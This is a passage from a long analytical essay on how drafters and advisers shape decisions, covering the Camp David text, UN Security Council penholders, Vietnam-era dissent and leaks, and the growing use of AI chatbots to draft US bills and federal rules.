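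Some of the later changes to the Sinai text were important. Carter's draft listed Egyptian sovereignty among the matters to negotiate, while the signed text lists it as agreed, which favoured Egypt. His draft also referred to the withdrawal of Israeli "personnel", which could have included settlers, but the signed text mentions only armed forces. Sadat insisted that the settlers leave and Begin wouldn't promise it, so they left the question to a vote in Israel's parliament.

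Sadat and Begin could each still refuse the whole agreement. On 15 September Sadat decided to go home. He worried that if he signed a text with Carter but Begin did not, later negotiations would start from that text and he would have to concede more. Carter persuaded him to stay.

Begin's refusal of one clause had longer consequences. The last American draft barred new settlements in the West Bank and Gaza during the negotiations. *Note Prepared by President Carter* records that Begin objected late on 16 September and suggested alternatives, including a three-month limit. Carter left the meeting believing that Begin had accepted the longer freeze. The Israeli record, in the Center for Israel Education's *Protocol of Conversation*, mentions only three months. Israel's foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, later said that the Israelis had never accepted Carter's wording, though he didn't doubt that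 Carter thought they had (the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State*).

According to another State Department record, Sadat had signed partly because Carter was convinced that Begin had agreed. Without a clause in the agreement, Sadat had nothing to enforce. The omission suited Begin, since Israel could keep building unless the agreement prohibited it.

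Much of this history depends on Carter's diary and memoirs. The State Department's *Editorial Note* says that many of his meetings left no official record, and that nobody has found any record of what the American drafters discussed among themselves. So we can see which wording changed, but often not who first suggested the change or why.

### Penholders in the Security Council

The same three countries have written most of the first drafts of UN Security Council resolutions for well over a decade. Five of the Council's fifteen members are permanent and can each veto a resolution, and the other ten serve for two years. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto to pass.

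The country that usually drafts the UN Security Council's texts on a subject is called its penholder. It also leads the negotiations, often calls the emergency meetings and speaks first. Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026) traces how this practice developed. In the early 1990s the Council's president, a post that rotates monthly, generally ran negotiations with all the members. By the late 2000s France, Britain and the United States were penholders on the vast majority of country-specific subjects. The practice is informal, and most penholders have designated themselves, according to SCProcedure's *2026 Security Council Penholders / Lead Countries* (2026).

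When a peacekeeping mission needs renewing, the penholder may first show a draft to the other permanent members. It then circulates a text to all fifteen Security Council members, who go through it line by line, usually over two or three weeks. After a round of comments, the penholder puts the text under a silence procedure, which treats it as agreed unless a member objects by a deadline. Members who object can win further changes, but by then the penholder may have settled the main points with the countries that hold vetoes.

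Elected members of the UN Security Council have complained for years that they join negotiations too late and that a few countries, known as penholders, do too much of the drafting. In 2011 India's ambassador told the Council that it took a new member quite a while to work out which country was the penholder on which issue, and that he couldn't see why permanent members should have a monopoly on the role. China and Russia have made similar complaints, and in 2024 they accused the three main penholders of setting artificial deadlines.

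The complaint about deadlines has some merit. A penholder may see a long negotiation as a disadvantage because it gives other members time to raise difficult questions. If a mission's mandate is about to expire, those members may accept wording they dislike to keep the mission going.

A penholder can also gain from what it leaves out. In February 2025 the United States alone drafted a Security Council resolution calling for a swift end to the war in Ukraine. The text didn't mention Russia's full-scale invasion or reaffirm Ukraine's territorial integrity. Five European members were disappointed and abstained, but the resolution passed with the other ten votes. France and Britain could have vetoed it, but that would have meant blocking a call for peace.

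The three countries defend their role by citing their experience and staff. Elected members leave after two years, often just as they have learned the subject, much like British ministers. The three countries also blame the Council's difficulties on wider political quarrels. Security Council Report largely agrees that the recent vetoes and split votes have more to do with conflicting interests than with how penholders negotiate.

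Elected members have won some changes. The Council acknowledged in 2014 that any member could be a penholder, and in 2023 it adopted a note asking penholders to share drafts early and consult everyone. Since 2022 the three countries have shared the pen more often, as the United States did with Panama on Haiti. But the three choose their partners, usually countries that already agree with them, and some partnerships seem mostly nominal.

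In May 2026 France, Britain and the United States still led or shared the drafting on 34 of the UN Security Council's 45 active subjects. Going by Security Council Report's lists, they wrote or co-wrote 37 of the 44 resolutions adopted in 2025, including 28 that one of them wrote alone. Elected members wrote four without a permanent member. Sharing has declined slightly in recent years, and some shared arrangements, such as the one on Colombia, have ended.

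### Rival texts, expert opponents and time

A drafter gains much less from a well-placed definition when the other side has people who will spot it. On 13 September 1978 Carter spent nearly eleven hours revising the Camp David text with Aharon Barak, Israel's attorney general, and Osama el-Baz of the Egyptian delegation. Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, continued the work with them for more than six hours the next day. Barak and el-Baz could both propose wording and check how each change affected the rest of the text. Murt, by contrast, had only a memo that didn't include the bill.

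Opponents of a draft can write a rival text instead of trying to change the first one clause by clause. In 2011 the United States circulated a draft that renewed the UN force on the Golan Heights, between Israel and Syria, and included long passages on Syria's political crisis. Russia responded with a draft that kept the old technical wording. The two countries merged their drafts into a text that mentioned events in the area where the force operated but left out the protests against Syria's government. They have drafted these renewals together ever since.

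China became the sole penholder on Afghanistan later in 2025 in a similar way. That February, China and Pakistan circulated a draft on the UN mission there, and the next day the United States and South Korea circulated another. Members agreed that China, which was president that month, would lead the talks and merge the two drafts. China had also produced the 2023 note on penholders by combining competing drafts, one from the elected members and one from France.

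Writing a rival draft achieves little unless its author can win votes for it or block the competing one. Russia has often proposed its own drafts in response to Western ones. Most failed to win enough support, but Russia has vetoed many of the Western drafts. In March 2024 the Security Council's ten elected members jointly wrote a resolution calling for a ceasefire in Gaza during Ramadan, and it passed. They then wrote three more on Gaza. Each won fourteen votes, but the United States vetoed all three.

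Extra time helps opponents only if the old arrangement can continue while they negotiate. The Council can extend a mission for a few months on its existing terms, as it did for Afghanistan in March 2026. This works much like Oregon's safety net for school budgets, because members no longer have to choose between accepting the penholder's text and losing the mission.

The Council's three African members sometimes prefer to leave drafting to another member, the penholder. Drafting takes staff that small missions may lack, and a country that shares the drafting has to soften its own demands to reach a compromise. So the African members advise the penholder privately and keep pressing for what they want. They can do this because almost nothing on Africa now passes without their support, and penholders have begun consulting them before circulating a draft.

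## Dissent and leaks inside the US government during the Vietnam War

A drafter has less power when the other side has experts who can see what the draft would do. An adviser inside a government also has less power when a colleague has independent information and is willing to contradict him. During the Vietnam War, American presidents had several such people around them. CIA analysts disputed the army's count of the enemy, and a senior diplomat argued repeatedly against sending more troops. Later, a former Pentagon official gave the government's secret history of the war to the newspapers. These dissenters didn't stop the war from growing, although some of them probably helped to limit it later.

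### Counting the enemy

In 1967 the American military command in Saigon, under General William Westmoreland, put enemy forces in South Vietnam at just under 300,000. CIA analysts thought the total was about 500,000, and one of them, Sam Adams, put it at 600,000. Most of the gap came from irregulars, such as part-time village militias. The command's figure for irregulars, 112,760, hadn't changed for a year and a half.

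To estimate enemy strength, the command relied heavily on South Vietnamese officials, while the CIA also used intercepted radio messages. The command also had a reason to keep the total low, because it had been telling reporters that the enemy was getting weaker. Westmoreland's deputy warned in August that counting the militias would bring the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, and that the press would draw a gloomy conclusion.

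Richard Helms, the CIA's director, wanted one figure that every agency could accept. In September he sent George Carver, his special assistant for Vietnam, to Saigon to get it. Carver first cabled that Westmoreland had in effect ordered his staff not to go above 300,000, but within days Carver gave in. Ford, a former CIA officer, reports conflicting testimony in his history *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* about whether Helms told Carver to give in. Helms said in 1992 that he couldn't recall doing so, but that Carver knew he wanted the dispute settled, whatever figures they agreed on.

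| Date | Source | Enemy strength |
|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | Joint estimate by the intelligence agencies | 285,000 to 305,000 |
| Mid-1967 | Military command | Just under 300,000 |
| Mid-1967 | CIA analysts | About 500,000 |
| September 1967 | Saigon compromise | 249,000, plus 85,000 political workers and an unstated number of irregulars |
| November 1967 | Joint estimate | 188,000 to 208,000 |
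| May 1968 | Military agencies | 280,000 to 330,000 |
| May 1968 | CIA | 450,000 to 600,000 |

The total in the November estimate was nearly 100,000 lower than the previous year's, largely because it left out the militias and political workers. The CIA (1967) explained that these groups were still large but were "not offensive military forces", and that some of their members were among the enemy's military losses. American officers were therefore counting some militiamen when they died but not while they were alive, which made the enemy seem to shrink faster than it did.

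At the end of January 1968, the enemy attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive, using many irregulars. The command said that about 77,000 attackers had taken part and 38,600 had died. A CIA officer pointed out that at the usual rate of 1.5 wounded for each man killed, 96,500 attackers would have been killed or wounded, more than had taken part.

Carver still thought the Saigon command's figures were roughly right, because the enemy had been too weak to follow up the offensive. A senior CIA colleague called the evidence for the higher total "spongy". But military intelligence officers later testified that they had known the command's total was too low. The historian Edwin Moïse considers it established that the command deliberately distorted its estimates.

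### What Johnson knew

President Lyndon Johnson probably knew that the official figure was doubtful. The day after the November estimate came out, Helms told him that its figures conflicted with earlier ones and that he had considered not issuing it. A week later Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, warned Johnson that reporters might seize on the earlier underestimate. To Moïse, Johnson also seems to have known things that a 1982 television documentary suggested the command had hidden from him. The estimate was more likely to mislead the public and those officials who read only its opening summary.

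Johnson may not have lacked information. According to the National Security Archive, Helms wrote in his memoirs that Johnson told him he secretly agreed with those who wanted to leave Vietnam, but that the Kennedys would have torn him apart. If Johnson meant it, a more accurate count might not have changed his policy.

Ford thinks Helms may have given way on the numbers partly to protect the CIA's standing in his other disagreements with the military. The CIA was also arguing that bombing North Vietnam wasn't seriously hampering the enemy. According to the State Department, Helms sent Johnson a study in the week of the Saigon compromise that examined what would follow if the United States failed in Vietnam.

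### When two experts reveal more than one

Suppose a president's first guess is that the enemy has 300,000 soldiers. Of four captured documents, three should each raise his guess by 50,000 and one should lower it by 50,000, so anyone who read all four would say 400,000. The president doesn't know how many documents exist. His two advisers can hold back documents but can't forge them, and he believes whatever they show him.

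| What the advisers want | What they show him | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both want a low number | The one low document | 250,000 |
| Both want a high number | The three high documents | 450,000 |
| One wants a low number and the other a high one | All four | 400,000 |
| The same, but the second adviser has found only one of the high documents | One low and one high document | 300,000 |

A second adviser adds nothing if both want a low number, but if they want opposite things, each has a reason to show what the other would leave out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) showed that this can work even for a decision-maker who takes all the evidence at face value. It requires that whenever he is about to make the wrong decision, someone who would prefer the right one has the evidence to correct him. In the last row, the rival has a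 motive to correct him but lacks the evidence. Rivals who rely on the same incomplete files have this problem too, which also affects whether AI advisers could check one another.

Officials also need a reason to look for evidence. In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole considered an official whose reward depends only on what the decision-maker does. Evidence he finds for one side may cancel evidence he finds for the other and leave policy unchanged, so he has little reason to look for both. It can therefore be better to have two officials, each rewarded for making the case for a different side.

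In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied expert claims that the decision-maker can't check, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. They found that hearing two experts biased in the same direction is no better than hearing only the less biased one. Hearing two experts biased in opposite directions does help, and letting them reply to each other can help further.

In 1967 the CIA and the military command had different aims and partly separate sources. But Helms had asked them to agree on a figure before they reported to Johnson, so the estimate gave Johnson no second total to compare with the agreed one. An agency can also suppress dissent among its own staff. In February 1963 John McCone, then director of the CIA, sent back a pessimistic draft estimate on Vietnam and told the analysts to consult senior policymakers. The final version described the situation as improving.

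After Tet, Johnson asked the Wise Men, a group of current and former officials, to review the war. On 25 March 1968 they heard from a general, a State Department official and Carver. The general said the enemy had suffered a crushing defeat. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, compared the command's figures for enemy strength and losses. The figures implied that the enemy had hardly any soldiers left, so he asked whom the Americans were fighting.

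The next day most of the group told Johnson to stop bombing the North and seek negotiations. On 31 March he announced that he would seek talks and wouldn't run for re-election. Ford thinks the CIA's briefing helped change Johnson's mind, but that the offensive, public opposition and the defection of advisers who had supported the war mattered more.

### George Ball, the licensed dissenter

George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed the war from much closer to the president. In the autumn of 1964 he wrote a memo of about 75 pages challenging every assumption behind American policy. He recalled in *Interview I*, an oral history (Ball, 1971), that he dictated it at home in the middle of the night because he couldn't use his staff. He sent it to three senior colleagues, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, treated it "like a poisonous snake". Johnson was busy with his election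 campaign and didn't see it until about January.

In July 1965 Ball warned in a shorter memo, *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, that nobody could promise victory, however many hundred thousand troops the United States sent. He argued that once Americans began dying in large numbers, the government would find it almost impossible to stop short of its full aims. He wanted a settlement while the United States could still leave with relatively small losses. Later that month Johnson announced that he would raise the number of US troops in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000.

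James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House, thought the government had made Ball harmless by welcoming his dissent. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) called this the "domestication of dissenters". Whenever the government considered escalating, someone would ask Ball to put the opposing case. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, the others could feel that they had given him a fair hearing, and the escalation went ahead.

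Ball's opposition was also predictable. If an adviser objects to every proposal, his objection to the latest one doesn't show whether it is worse than the others. To judge that, his colleagues would have had to weigh his reasons, and it was easier to treat him as the official devil's advocate.

Thomson admitted that something similar had happened to him. His boss at the White House called Thomson his "favorite dove", and Thomson's duties included dealing with antiwar groups so that they wouldn't bother busier officials. He also had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

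Ball denied that his dissent was a performance. He thought the White House had spread the "devil's advocate" label after a newspaper columnist revealed that his first memo existed. Johnson knew the memos well enough to challenge Ball on particular pages without looking at them. Two or three times Johnson sided with Ball against the other advisers, but within a couple of weeks he did what they wanted. Ball believed he had slowed the escalation, and Thomson accepted that things might have got worse faster without Ball, though neither could know.

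Ball was probably sincere, and Johnson probably did listen to him. But the meetings could still have made Ball's colleagues more comfortable about escalating, and Thomson's argument depends only on that effect.

The memos may have had more effect on other people. According to The American Conservative, Johnson's aide Bill Moyers, the former secretary of state Dean Acheson and Clark Clifford credited Ball with helping to turn them against the war. Clifford was defence secretary by March 1968, and he and Acheson took part in the review that changed Johnson's policy. Ball's arguments, which failed in 1965, may therefore have helped end the escalation in 1968.

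Ball left in September 1966, and some critics thought he should have resigned much earlier. Thomson described an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials stay silent on one issue to keep their influence on the next. Unlike British ministers, American officials also have no seat in the legislature to return to if they resign. A resignation is more convincing than another memo because the official gives something up, but afterwards he no longer attends the meetings or sees the papers.

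### Multiple advocacy

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed organising disagreement deliberately, so that presidents wouldn't have to depend on a dissenter who happens to be brave. Advisers with different views would argue before the president, with enough time for a proper debate and without large inequalities in influence, expertise, information, staff or bargaining skill. A neutral official would strengthen the weaker side, find advocates for neglected options and bring in outside experts.

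Ball's position fell well short of this. He was the only dissenter among Johnson's top advisers and wrote his own memos, while McNamara had the whole Pentagon to prepare his case. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was the natural person to manage the debate, but by February 1965 he was recommending sustained bombing himself.

George also listed ways advice goes wrong. In one, advisers settle their disagreement without the president's knowledge and then bring him a unanimous recommendation. The 1967 estimate came close to this, although Johnson seems to have known about the disagreement.

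Multiple advocacy takes time, and George accepted that it doesn't guarantee a good decision. A president who has already decided can also hold the debate only to look open-minded, which puts every advocate in Ball's position.

### The Dissent Channel

In 1971 the State Department created the Dissent Channel, which lets staff send disagreements over policy directly to the department's leaders. The archivist David Langbart notes in *The Dissent Channel of the Department of State* that most accounts trace it to the controversies over Vietnam. A junior diplomat can use the channel to get a view to the top even if the ambassador disagrees with it. The department's rules promise a reply and forbid reprisals.

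The best-known dissent messages changed little. In April 1971, American diplomats in Dhaka protested their government's silence while Pakistan's army killed civilians in what is now Bangladesh. President Richard Nixon did not change his policy, and the consul general who had forwarded the protest soon lost his post. In July 2021, 23 members of the embassy staff in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could fall soon after American troops left, and it fell in August.

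These cases may make dissent messages seem less effective than they are, because the public usually hears of a message only when someone leaks it. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) reported that recent messages had led to new policies, but the messages remain classified, so outsiders can't check this.

In March 2025, ten officers from the department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) used the channel to oppose closing USAID and ending its programmes. *Defending Development* (2026), in the Foreign Service Journal, credits their message with prompting inquiries in Congress, but the journal's publisher, the diplomats' professional association, also gave the officers an award for sending it. USAID stopped running foreign aid programmes in July 2025.

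The State Department's Dissent Channel still exists. Under rules updated in January, employees can send messages through it without the review that many of their other statements need (State Department, 2026). The channel covers only policy, and one officer complained in The Foreign Service Journal that the department had no good equivalent for dissent about how it treats its staff.

The Dissent Channel brings objections to the department's leaders but gives the objector no power over the decision. It works best when leaders don't know about a problem and would want to fix it, whereas Johnson already knew what Ball thought.

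### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1967 McNamara ordered a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam, which grew to about 7,000 pages. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on it, came to oppose the war. He first gave much of the history to Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, but Fulbright didn't make it public. Ellsberg then turned to Neil Sheehan of the New York Times, which began publishing the history on 13 June 1971. Ellsberg had leaked to Sheehan before. According to Moïse, a March 1968 article based on Ellsberg's documents revealed the dispute over enemy numbers.

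The papers showed that in 1964 officials were planning to bomb North Vietnam while Johnson was campaigning as the candidate who would avoid a wider war. Officials had also drafted a resolution authorising force months before the reported attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin that August. When the administration asked Congress for such a resolution, it didn't reveal that covertly run South Vietnamese boats had just raided nearby islands. The papers also documented the warnings from Ball and the CIA, as Time reported.

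Leaked documents can also mislead, because a file of plans doesn't prove that the president had chosen one. A few weeks after publication, Ball denied that officials had agreed by September 1964 to start bombing. He said they were writing plans for every contingency, and that Johnson hadn't decided and didn't want to. Ball had served in that government, so he had some reason to defend it.

The government tried to stop publication, but on 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government hadn't justified blocking it. The ruling gave newspapers much stronger protection but didn't protect Ellsberg, who faced charges that could have put him in prison for life. A judge dismissed the charges in 1973 because of government misconduct. A White House team set up to stop leaks had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, and two of its leaders later helped organise the Watergate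 break-in that led to Nixon's resignation.

The effect on the war is harder to find. Nixon was already withdrawing troops, and the history covered only the years before he took office. American forces stayed until 1973.

### Why leaders put up with leaks

Governments condemn leaks but seldom prosecute leakers. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), the law professor David Pozen counted only about a dozen criminal cases in American history. He argued that prosecutions are rare partly because leakers are hard to catch, but also because senior officials benefit from a system that tolerates leaks.

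One benefit of tolerating leaks is that officials can plant stories. An official who wants to influence the public without taking responsibility can give information to a reporter anonymously. Readers are more likely to believe the story if they know that unauthorised leaks also happen. If the government punished every unauthorised leak, everyone would recognise any remaining leaks as official messages.

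Ball recalled that after the first Tonkin attack, he and his colleagues feared that Congress would demand something close to a declaration of war. He thought McNamara had suggested leaking news of a secret raid on North Vietnam, so that the attack would look like a confused response to the raid.

If Pozen is right, leaks are a less independent check on leaders than they appear, because leaders allow leaks partly for their usefulness and may crack down when one seriously harms them, as Nixon did.

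### When leaks and factions get in the way

Fear of leaks made the advice on Vietnam worse. Robert Komer, a senior official in Saigon, reportedly told Carver that if a report gave a much higher enemy total, "some dove in State will leak it to the press". McNamara was horrified that Ball had put his doubts on paper. Leaders who expect leaks also show their papers to fewer people. As Vietnam became more sensitive, Thomson saw senior generalists take over and specialists lose access even to the briefing papers.

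Leaks can also block decisions that an elected leader has the right to make. In July 1971, less than a month after the first Pentagon Papers article, Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing to begin repairing relations with China. An official who opposed the visit might have wrecked it by telling a reporter.

Rival agencies can obstruct a president too. In 1970 and 1971 a navy clerk copied hundreds of documents from Kissinger and his staff and passed them to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who distrusted the president's foreign policy. The chiefs needed to know what Nixon was planning, and he was keeping a great deal from them. But they were his subordinates, and knowing his plans in advance could have helped them resist decisions that were his to make.

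Leakers also choose what the public sees, as any adviser chooses what to show a president. Ellsberg withheld the volumes on secret peace contacts from the newspapers because he didn't want to disrupt negotiations. That decision was probably responsible, but no voter or elected official had authorized him to make it.

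## Bills and regulations drafted by AI

By late 2026, people were using AI to draft bills in the US House of Representatives and rules in some federal agencies. An aide who asks a chatbot for a bill and gets forty pages back in a few minutes may not know what is in it, unlike the officials who wrote the papers that Ellsberg leaked. The member of Congress who introduces the bill may know even less. Humans still approve these texts, but how much they decide depends on who chose the aim, who reviewed the draft and whether anyone involved could have spotted a policy choice hidden in the wording.

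### Chatbot drafts in the House

Nonpartisan lawyers in the House's Office of the Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into legal text. According to an August 2026 Politico report, congressional staff and outside groups were sending the office drafts written with Claude and ChatGPT. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that the journalist interviewed eight current and former officials. One anonymous person who had advised the office on AI said its lawyers spend longer fixing such a draft than they would writing their own. This comparison is based only on that person's impression.

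Small errors in these drafts can greatly change a law. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* mentions drafts with wrong terms and incorrect citations of earlier laws. Wade Ballou, who ran the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI will miss whether a pot of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. For someone who pays tax at 22%, a $1,000 credit is worth $1,000 but a $1,000 deduction is worth only $220. A grant can reach people who owe no tax.

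The office was already busy. In March 2026 its head, Warren Burke, testified that it had prepared 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023–24, nearly three times as many as members introduced. According to Stan, he also said that the office had 78 attorneys, 59% more than in the Congress of 2019–20. Their average experience had fallen by 22%, and 58% of them had served less than ten years.

Chatbots can't explain most of the growth in bills. House members introduced 6,536 bills in 2015–16 and 10,564 in 2023–24 (Burke 2025, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*), and about four fifths of that rise came before 2023. ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel also hired enough attorneys to keep the number of introduced bills per attorney about the same in 2023–24 as in 2017–18. In the first 60 days of the new Congress in 2025, the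 office received 72% more requests than in the same period two years earlier. Chatbots may have contributed to that increase, since it is easier to ask for a bill when a first draft takes minutes, but Burke didn't say they had.

To cope, the office set up its first "formatting only" track, which lets clients who already have a draft get it formatted without legal review. This may be reasonable for a bill that a member introduces only to make a point. But it also lets a member get a draft from a chatbot, have the office format it, and introduce it before any lawyer has checked the substance.

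Review of a bill used to start before anyone had drafted it. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned staff about their policy choices, the likely consequences and the alternatives before he wrote the law. In the mid-1990s, the House's tax committee stopped debating concepts alone and began requiring legislative language beforehand. Chatbots have therefore sped up a change that was already under way thirty years ago. Politico was also told that aides who draft with AI no longer have to learn a subject as deeply, so they might struggle to answer Hussey's questions even if someone asked them.

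It can be hard to find out afterwards what a chatbot contributed to a bill. In June 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida posted material that suggested a staffer had used Claude to draft legislation. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* reports that Luna then seemed to confirm in a post that Claude had at least edited a bill, but deleted it and posted instead that Claude had only summarised the bill.

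### A definition that moves money

Engadget reports that AI drafts sometimes define "state" as only the 50 states, which leaves out Washington, DC, and tribal nations. Suppose a congresswoman wants to spend $1 billion on replacing lead water pipes, and her aide asks a chatbot for a bill that divides the money among the states by population. A definition near the start of the draft limits "state" to the 50 states. The aide reads the clauses on money and deadlines closely but skims the definitions.

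The table shows roughly what four places would get, using their 2024 populations.

| | "State" covers the 50 states | "State" also covers Washington, DC, and Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|
| California | $116.2 million | $114.9 million |
| Wyoming | $1.73 million | $1.71 million |
| Washington, DC | Nothing | $2.0 million |
| Puerto Rico | Nothing | $9.3 million |

The narrow definition takes about $11 million from Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico and gives each of the 50 states about 1% more, which is too little for most of them to notice. Both places have good reason to object, but they have no senators, and their delegates in the House can't vote on whether a bill passes.

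In the fishing treaty example, the country that wrote the definition of a vessel knew whom it was exempting. But nobody chose to leave Puerto Rico out of the congresswoman's bill to replace lead pipes. The chatbot may have produced that definition simply because similar wording is common in the texts it learned from.

An experienced drafting lawyer would probably catch the problem, because federal programmes often list Washington, the territories and tribes separately. But a lawyer who is only formatting the bill has no reason to look for it. Washington's delegate might spot it later if her staff read the pipe bill's definitions.

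A better model might include Washington without being asked, but it still couldn't know whether the congresswoman wants Puerto Rico included, so someone has to ask her. TaxProf Blog suggests AI could help restore some of the lost expertise if aides worked through a bill with it step by step instead of requesting a finished text. For instance, the aide could ask the chatbot to list everything the draft settles that he hadn't specified, then take the list to the congresswoman. This would take a few minutes and be reasonably close to what Hussey did.

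### Rules drafted with Gemini

A federal agency publishes a proposed rule with a preamble that explains it. The preamble is often much longer than the rule, and judges rely on it when somebody challenges the rule.

In December 2025 the Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini could write proposed rules. ProPublica, which obtained records and interviewed six staff members, reports that the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. One attendee remembered him calling most of what goes into preambles "word salad". He typed in a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced what looked like a proposed rule, but another attendee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation.

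The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues the following month that it shouldn't take Gemini more than 20 minutes to draft a rule. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

At 20 minutes a draft, one person with Gemini could produce 24 drafts in an eight-hour day. If a specialist needs two days to check each one properly, checking all 24 would take her more than two months. The department also had fewer specialists, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since Donald Trump returned to office.

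Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, thinks agencies should produce AI text no faster than people can check it. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Ascher argues that agencies shouldn't use AI where checking the answer takes as much effort as doing the work. An agency lawyer can check whether AI has correctly described how a rule fits with one court case, but checking that the rule is consistent with every relevant case is much harder. Ascher also wants reviewers to see the prompts, because a leading question can produce a one-sided draft. In the lead-pipe example, a reviewer could see from the prompt that nobody had asked for the narrow definition.

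The Transportation plan may be less advanced than it sounded. Zerzan called the department "the point of the spear", but two federal technology officials doubted this, and one told ProPublica it was mostly marketing. Still, a staff member said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which it hadn't yet published.

Other agencies have used AI for different parts of the process. According to Ascher, the Treasury reported a tool that can pick out regulations to repeal and draft the documents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to classify each public comment as supporting or opposing a proposal, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report.

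The largest plans came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk once led. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* describes a DOGE tool meant to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. A DOGE associate also built a program called SweetREX and pitched it to the housing department. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes such uses, says it is unclear whether anyone there used it.

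### What agencies disclose

*Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) explains that a 2022 law requires agencies to publish lists of the ways they use AI. Such a list can show that an agency has a drafting tool without showing which rules the agency used it to help write. Much of what the public knows about the Transportation plan comes from leaked notes and anonymous staff.

In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher proposes using public comments to ask agencies how they used AI on particular rules, since agencies probably have to respond to a serious legal argument for disclosure. Governing for Impact did this when the federal personnel office proposed a rule on civil servants' job protections. It asked whether the office had used AI and, if so, which product it used, what the prompts and outputs were, and how staff had checked the results. Ascher concedes that the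 law may not require agencies to disclose every use. Democracy Forward, a legal group, has instead sued for records on the use of AI to cut regulations.

Former officials think courts could strike down agencies' rules if the agencies are secretive about their use of AI or rely on it too much. Government Executive (2025) quotes Dan Berkowitz, a former member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, as saying that opponents might ask in court how far a decision was the agency's own, who had shaped the model, and whether industry had paid for it. Courts require agencies to make reasoned decisions, and an agency that can't explain how its AI system reached a conclusion may have trouble showing that its decision was reasoned. But agencies have long relied on complicated computer models, and Ascher points out that they are allowed to if they explain the model's assumptions and methods.

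A court may also see nothing wrong with a regulation drafted by AI. An article in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes a hypothetical case in which the housing department uses AI to draft a proposal repealing a rule, analyse all the comments and write the replies, with a person reviewing each draft. The public might get a more detailed proposal than usual and individual answers to more comments. When officials had to write the answers themselves, a good answer was some evidence that an official had thought about the comment. AI saves much of that work, so it may weaken the restraint that McCubbins and colleagues expected procedure to provide.

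### Porto Alegre and the Emirates

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked ChatGPT to write it and revealed this only after it became law. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) calls it the first law written entirely by AI. Rosário chose the aim, and his colleagues had a good chance of spotting a bad clause because the text was short and the subject simple. They might have read it more carefully if they had known that ChatGPT drafted it.

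In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a much larger plan, a system to link federal and local laws with court rulings and public services so that AI could suggest changes to the law. The government hoped to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The cabinet sets the aims, and the Federal National Council has a mainly advisory role. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half its members. Review therefore depends largely on the government's own officials. If they use the same system to learn how a law is working and to propose a replacement, they will need another source to judge whether the replacement is a good idea.

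### Who gains influence

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue that AI could make legislators more independent. A legislator with few staff often takes text from lobbyists, as the history of model bills shows. Schneier and Sanders would prefer that she turn her own principles into legal language, using a trustworthy AI system that she alone controls. They report that by the end of 2024 about a fifth of state legislative staff in the United States were using AI and another two fifths were considering it.

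Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, works much as they recommend. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that Vermont legislators have no offices or paid staff. Priestley used AI to compare how states protect the data they hold, and found a California law. She then consulted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and introduced a bill based on that law. An interest group was still involved, but she had found the law herself and approached the group with a question.

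AI could also make Congress less dependent on agencies. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges need no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. BPC Action, an advocacy group, argues that Congress must now be more explicit about the powers it delegates. AI supplies some of the skill and time needed to write more explicit laws, though agencies may still have the best information on technical points.

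But Schneier and Sanders also write that legislative offices could hand their own power to party leaders or powerful interest groups if they use AI mainly to write up what those groups want. A lobbyist can use the same chatbots as a legislator and has more time to refine the prompt. Priestley told McQue that policy staff worry about lobbyists using AI to write amendments that reach a committee without a thorough legal review, though she knew of no case of this happening.

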